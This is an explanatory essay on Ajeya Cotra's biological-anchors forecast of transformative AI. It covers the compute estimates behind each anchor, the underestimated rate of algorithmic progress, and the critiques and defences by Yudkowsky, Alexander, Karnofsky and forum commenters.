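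*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which documents a newer forecasting model, calls the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good compared with what others were saying at the time. It credits Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, with predicting the late 2020s in about 2000. It also lists two forecasts by Moravec, one from 1988 for 2010 and one from 1999 for 2040. The 2010 date was for a $10 million supercomputer. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach the same level in 2030. The choice of machine thus moved his date by 20 years, as much as a ten-thousandfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power would if machines' computing power doubled every 18 months.

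### Training a model the size of a brain

Neither man's date allowed for the cost of training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when somebody would first be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She first estimated the computing power needed to run the model. Her central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s, taken from Carlsmith's work, and she raised it to 10^16 for an AI model because she thought 2020 designs were less efficient than the brain. She then estimated the number of parameters. A typical network does 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and a model that reacts at human speed would run 0.1 to 10 times a second. Dividing 10^16 by the product of these two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters.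 Her central value was 3×10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

The cost of training follows from three quantities:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

A second of experience is the amount of text or play that a person would get through in a second. Cotra estimated from language models that the number of examples needed grows as roughly the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore needs about six times as many examples. Each example takes ten times as much computation, so training takes about 60 times as much computation in total.

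Cotra was least sure about the seconds per example, which she called the effective horizon. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at every word, so its horizon is about a second. A model that handles customer-service calls might not get feedback until the end of a call, a few minutes at most. But people can learn a new profession over months or years, and evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting decades. If a model has to learn how to learn in the same way, each example might be a year long.

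She considered three ranges, with middle values of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and a year. For the shortest, the formula gives

10^16 FLOP per second × 32 seconds × 3×10^13 examples ≈ 10^31 FLOP

Each thousandfold increase in the horizon adds at least three orders of magnitude to the cost.

### The other anchors

Cotra called each of these starting points an anchor and added three more. Under the lifetime anchor, training a machine takes about as much computation as a person's brain does from birth to adulthood. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s their brain has done about 10^24 FLOP.

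She thought this far too low and multiplied it by 1,000, because machines were learning much less efficiently than people. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had needed 10,000 lifetimes of practice to play the video game StarCraft II. Babies may also be born with some knowledge of faces, objects and language that a machine has to learn.

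For the genome anchor, Cotra still assumed that running the model takes as much computing power as the brain and that each training example lasts a year, but she cut the number of parameters to 750 million, one for each byte in the human genome. The genome is a compact set of instructions for growing a brain that then learns, so it doesn't have to specify every synapse. Cotra doubted that researchers could find anything as compact. She pointed out that a mouse's genome is the same size as a human's. The anchor implies that about $2 million of training should be enough for a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games as a person does, and nobody had managed that.

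The evolution anchor counts all the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for most of the total. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time, each doing 10,000 FLOP/s, which makes 10^25 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. Today's seven or eight billion people together do slightly fewer FLOP/s than the nematodes.

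She thought developers could probably search for intelligence more efficiently than evolution did. Ecology sets the size of animal populations, so there were far more animals than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of ability. At evolution's rate of computation, AlphaStar's entire training would have taken less than a second.

Finally, Cotra ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and discounted values up to 10^27 FLOP. AlphaStar's training run cost only about $1 million, so if that much computation had been enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median tenfold. Each weight in the table is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the least computation that would be enough to train transformative AI with the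 methods of 2020.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of hours | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

She says the weights are her own judgement. She took the network with year-long examples as a cautious default and thought there was an 80% chance that it, or something needing less computation, would work. The remaining question was how far researchers could shorten the examples, and people she talked to disagreed about this more than about the brain.

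### From required compute to a year

Three trends determine when anyone can afford the required training. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and double in cost every two years after that, and that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. The calculation for the anchor with the largest weight, hour-long examples, runs as follows:

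1. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. By 2042, after almost nine halvings of the price, it buys about 4.5×10^19.
2. Spending on the largest run grows from $1 billion in 2025 to about $360 billion in 2042.
3. Multiplying the two gives 1.6×10^31 FLOP that somebody could afford.
4. Better methods have meanwhile cut the requirement in half 11 times, from 3×10^34 to 1.5×10^31 FLOP.

The supply of compute meets the requirement in 2042. Cotra's overall median was later, partly because she let each trend level off. For example, she capped spending at 1% of the gross domestic product of the largest economy. She also gave 35% of the weight to possibilities that need more compute than this anchor. *Biological Anchors*, a review by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her odds as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median earlier, to 2040.

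### The growth rates she got wrong

By 2026 most people who make such forecasts thought a median in the 2050s was much too late. That February, Alexander revisited the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's 2025 comparison of its assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published a later version of her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's data it grew 10.7-fold a year.

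The two forecasters were close on spending and prices, even though data centres grew so much. Most of their error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to make each FLOP about 30% more useful per year. The measured gain was about 200% per year, or a factor of three, and more recent estimates based on tests of ability are higher.

Cotra had warned that this was the weakest part of her work and that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which found that a 2019 network needed 44 times less training compute than one from 2012 to reach the same score at recognising images. Compute requirements had therefore halved every 16 months, a gain in efficiency of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress than this, because nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative task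 or optimise for it directly. Alexander explains the remaining gap by arguing that matching a score from 2012 was an easy target. Researchers had already found most of the improvements available there, while methods for the hardest tasks could still improve a great deal.

To see how much the growth rate matters, suppose that the largest training run in 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, as GPT-3's did, and that effective compute has grown at a constant rate since.

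| Anchor | Year reached at 3.6-fold a year | Year reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Examples of seconds | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Examples of hours | 2041 | 2031 |
| Examples of a year | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The higher rate brings the most heavily weighted anchor forward by ten years. Correcting algorithmic progress alone would bring it forward by about eight. The higher rate also cuts the time needed to cover the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors from 23 years to 12, so it matters less which anchor is right. The calculation ignores limits on spending and chip production, which would delay the dates in the later rows most.

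Davidson's model also allows for AI that speeds up AI research. Its original median forecast was in the early 2040s, but Alexander reports that it moves to 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Alexander concludes that one badly estimated parameter spoiled a forecast that was otherwise mostly right.

Growth rates explain only part of that move. Correcting them alone moves the date in Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2034. The other correction lowers the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP, and would move the date to 2032 by itself. The lower requirement is based on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, plus the compute Davidson thought it would take to get from there to all of them, and not on the brain. If 2030 turns out to be right, it will be much stronger evidence for the way he modelled growth than for the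 original anchors.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and machines use computing power too differently for anyone to estimate what one needs from what the other uses. The computing power needed for human-level AI will depend on the method its builders choose, while the brain's depends on what evolution found. On this view, multiplying the brain's figure by a factor for inefficiency does not help, because nobody knows the factor for a method that does not exist yet.

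Cotra's examples give this some support. AlphaStar used about a tenth as much compute as a human brain does in 32 years, and learned one video game, StarCraft. GPT-3 used about as much as AlphaStar and wrote passable prose on almost any subject, but could not play StarCraft. Nearly the same amount of computation produced quite different abilities, neither of them much like a tenth of a person's.

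Yudkowsky also argued that human-level AI should come sooner than the report suggested. If deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find a better method before then, and if it was going to take less time, the forecast was too late anyway. Alexander grants that Yudkowsky was basically right about this, though so far the existing approach has worked and no new one has replaced it.

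One reply is that the anchors were never meant to be a precise forecast. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, argued this in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while accepting most of the specific criticisms he had heard. For example, if repeating evolution would very probably be enough to produce human-level AI, then the year in which somebody can afford 10^41 FLOP is a late limit on its arrival, and any method that needs less computation would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky's objection weakens a limit of this kind much less than a median. But a late limit is not much use to people who want to know whether human-level AI is five or thirty years away, and readers mostly remembered the forecast of the 2050s.

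### Alexander's defence and the replies

Alexander defends the report's structure while accepting that its date was wrong. He argues that Cotra was right to expect progress to come from ever more compute, with better methods acting as a multiplier on it, and to expect both to grow fairly smoothly. He sees only two sharp changes in the trends, a jump in the growth of training runs around 2010 and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The first happened before the report, and he thinks the second was too small to be the kind of revolution Yudkowsky expected.

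He is also not worried about the stranger anchors. He says the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network trained on examples lasting hours to days barely changes the result. That is true with Cotra's weights, which put the middle of the distribution inside that anchor, but it would not be true if the shortest examples had a weight of 60%.

Alexander thinks the anchor based on training examples that last seconds has been ruled out, because AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours and still haven't transformed the world. He seems to confuse the length of a training example, which is what Cotra means by horizon, with the length of the tasks a finished model can do. Cotra described a view in which models would learn most of what they need by predicting the next word, and the resulting skills would carry over to longer tasks. Developers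 have since added reinforcement learning on longer tasks, but the progress of language models fits that view fairly well. This makes the anchor with short examples, which requires less computation, more plausible than it was in 2020.

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter replying to Alexander objected to averaging anchors at all. The commenter compared it to an economist who predicts growth of 2.5% while giving a 10% probability to the Second Coming ending all work and another 10% to aliens arriving with advanced technology. The extremes might cancel, but the prime minister would have good reason to doubt the rest of the forecast. The commenter put the nematodes in the same category, since what each worm computes has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. A chain of rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so and the errors partly offset one another, but not when one of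 the guesses has nothing to do with the answer.

The same reply disputed that the trends had been smooth. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used only two or three times as much as GPT-4. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer, and the report did not account for that. A commenter answered that this source of progress runs out quickly, because running a model for long enough on a problem costs more than hiring a person.

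Some also suspect that Cotra's conclusion came before her calculation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 project, recalls changing the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky responded that a method that gives 2030 or 2050 equally easily is a way to express an intuition. Kokotajlo partly agreed, but said that working through the model had also changed his intuition. Alexander doubts that social pressure explains Cotra's date, since Hernandez and Brown's study was almost the only measurement of algorithmic progress she could have used.

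Cotra could more easily have avoided treating the growth rates as fixed numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had criticised this before Alexander's article. If the model had included a range of possible rates, it would have given more probability to early dates. Cotra's estimates of the computing requirement spanned 13 orders of magnitude, but she allowed for almost no uncertainty in the growth rates, which turned out to matter most.

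### How Cotra rated the algorithms of 2020

A less noticed problem is how to convert the brain's FLOP/s into a machine's. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a point about this from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that the AI methods of 2020 were about two and a half orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. She based this mostly on comparisons between technology and nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, along with the energy efficiency of a V100 chip.

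Schneider-Joseph objects that most of these comparisons do not depend on the AI methods of 2020. How well a dialysis machine compares with a kidney, for example, does not depend on progress in AI research. The same reasoning would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040, although algorithms improve enormously in 40 years. This is a problem because the forecast counts algorithmic progress from 2020. If its starting point does not depend on the year, the model has no real measure of how far the methods had advanced by then.

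The effect on the date is moderate. Cotra's net adjustment was only one order of magnitude, because she also thought a useful AI model would not need to do many of the things a brain evolved to do. If the methods of 2020 were ten times better than she assumed, the model would be ten times smaller and would take about 60 times less computation to train. That would bring the date forward by about three years if training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, and by under two years if it grows 10.7-fold.

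### What the brain estimate added

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, which become about seven in training compute. Growth in compute would take 13 years to cover that range at 3.6-fold a year, and seven years at 10.7-fold. The uncertainty about the brain is therefore about as large as the ten-year error that the growth rates caused, and similar to the uncertainty about whether examples have to last seconds or a year. People have been able to measure the growth rates since 2020, but nobody will know how much compute transformative AI requires until somebody builds it.

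The brain gave Cotra a reason to expect that very large networks would be worth building, at a time when the biggest had cost a few million dollars to train. It also gave her an approximate target size. AI systems have so far needed much smaller networks. The largest have about 10^11 to 10^12 parameters, hundreds to thousands of times fewer than her 3×10^14. If methods have improved between threefold and sixfold a year, a 2026 model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP would have needed between 7×10^28 and 5×10^30 FLOP with the methods of 2020. That is more than her lifetime anchor but less than her estimates for training any of the brain-sized networks. Models trained with this much compute can find proofs of famous conjectures but still fall short in ordinary office work, a combination that doesn't match any of the anchors.

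Some forecasters who once relied on this method now use AI test results instead of a comparison with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* still measures progress in effective compute, but it sets the amount required by extending METR's trend in the length of programming tasks AI can complete, which the forecasters consider better evidence. This approach also gives unstable forecasts. In December 2025 the forecasters moved their median for the full automation of coding from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032, mostly because they had changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research and only slightly because of new evidence.
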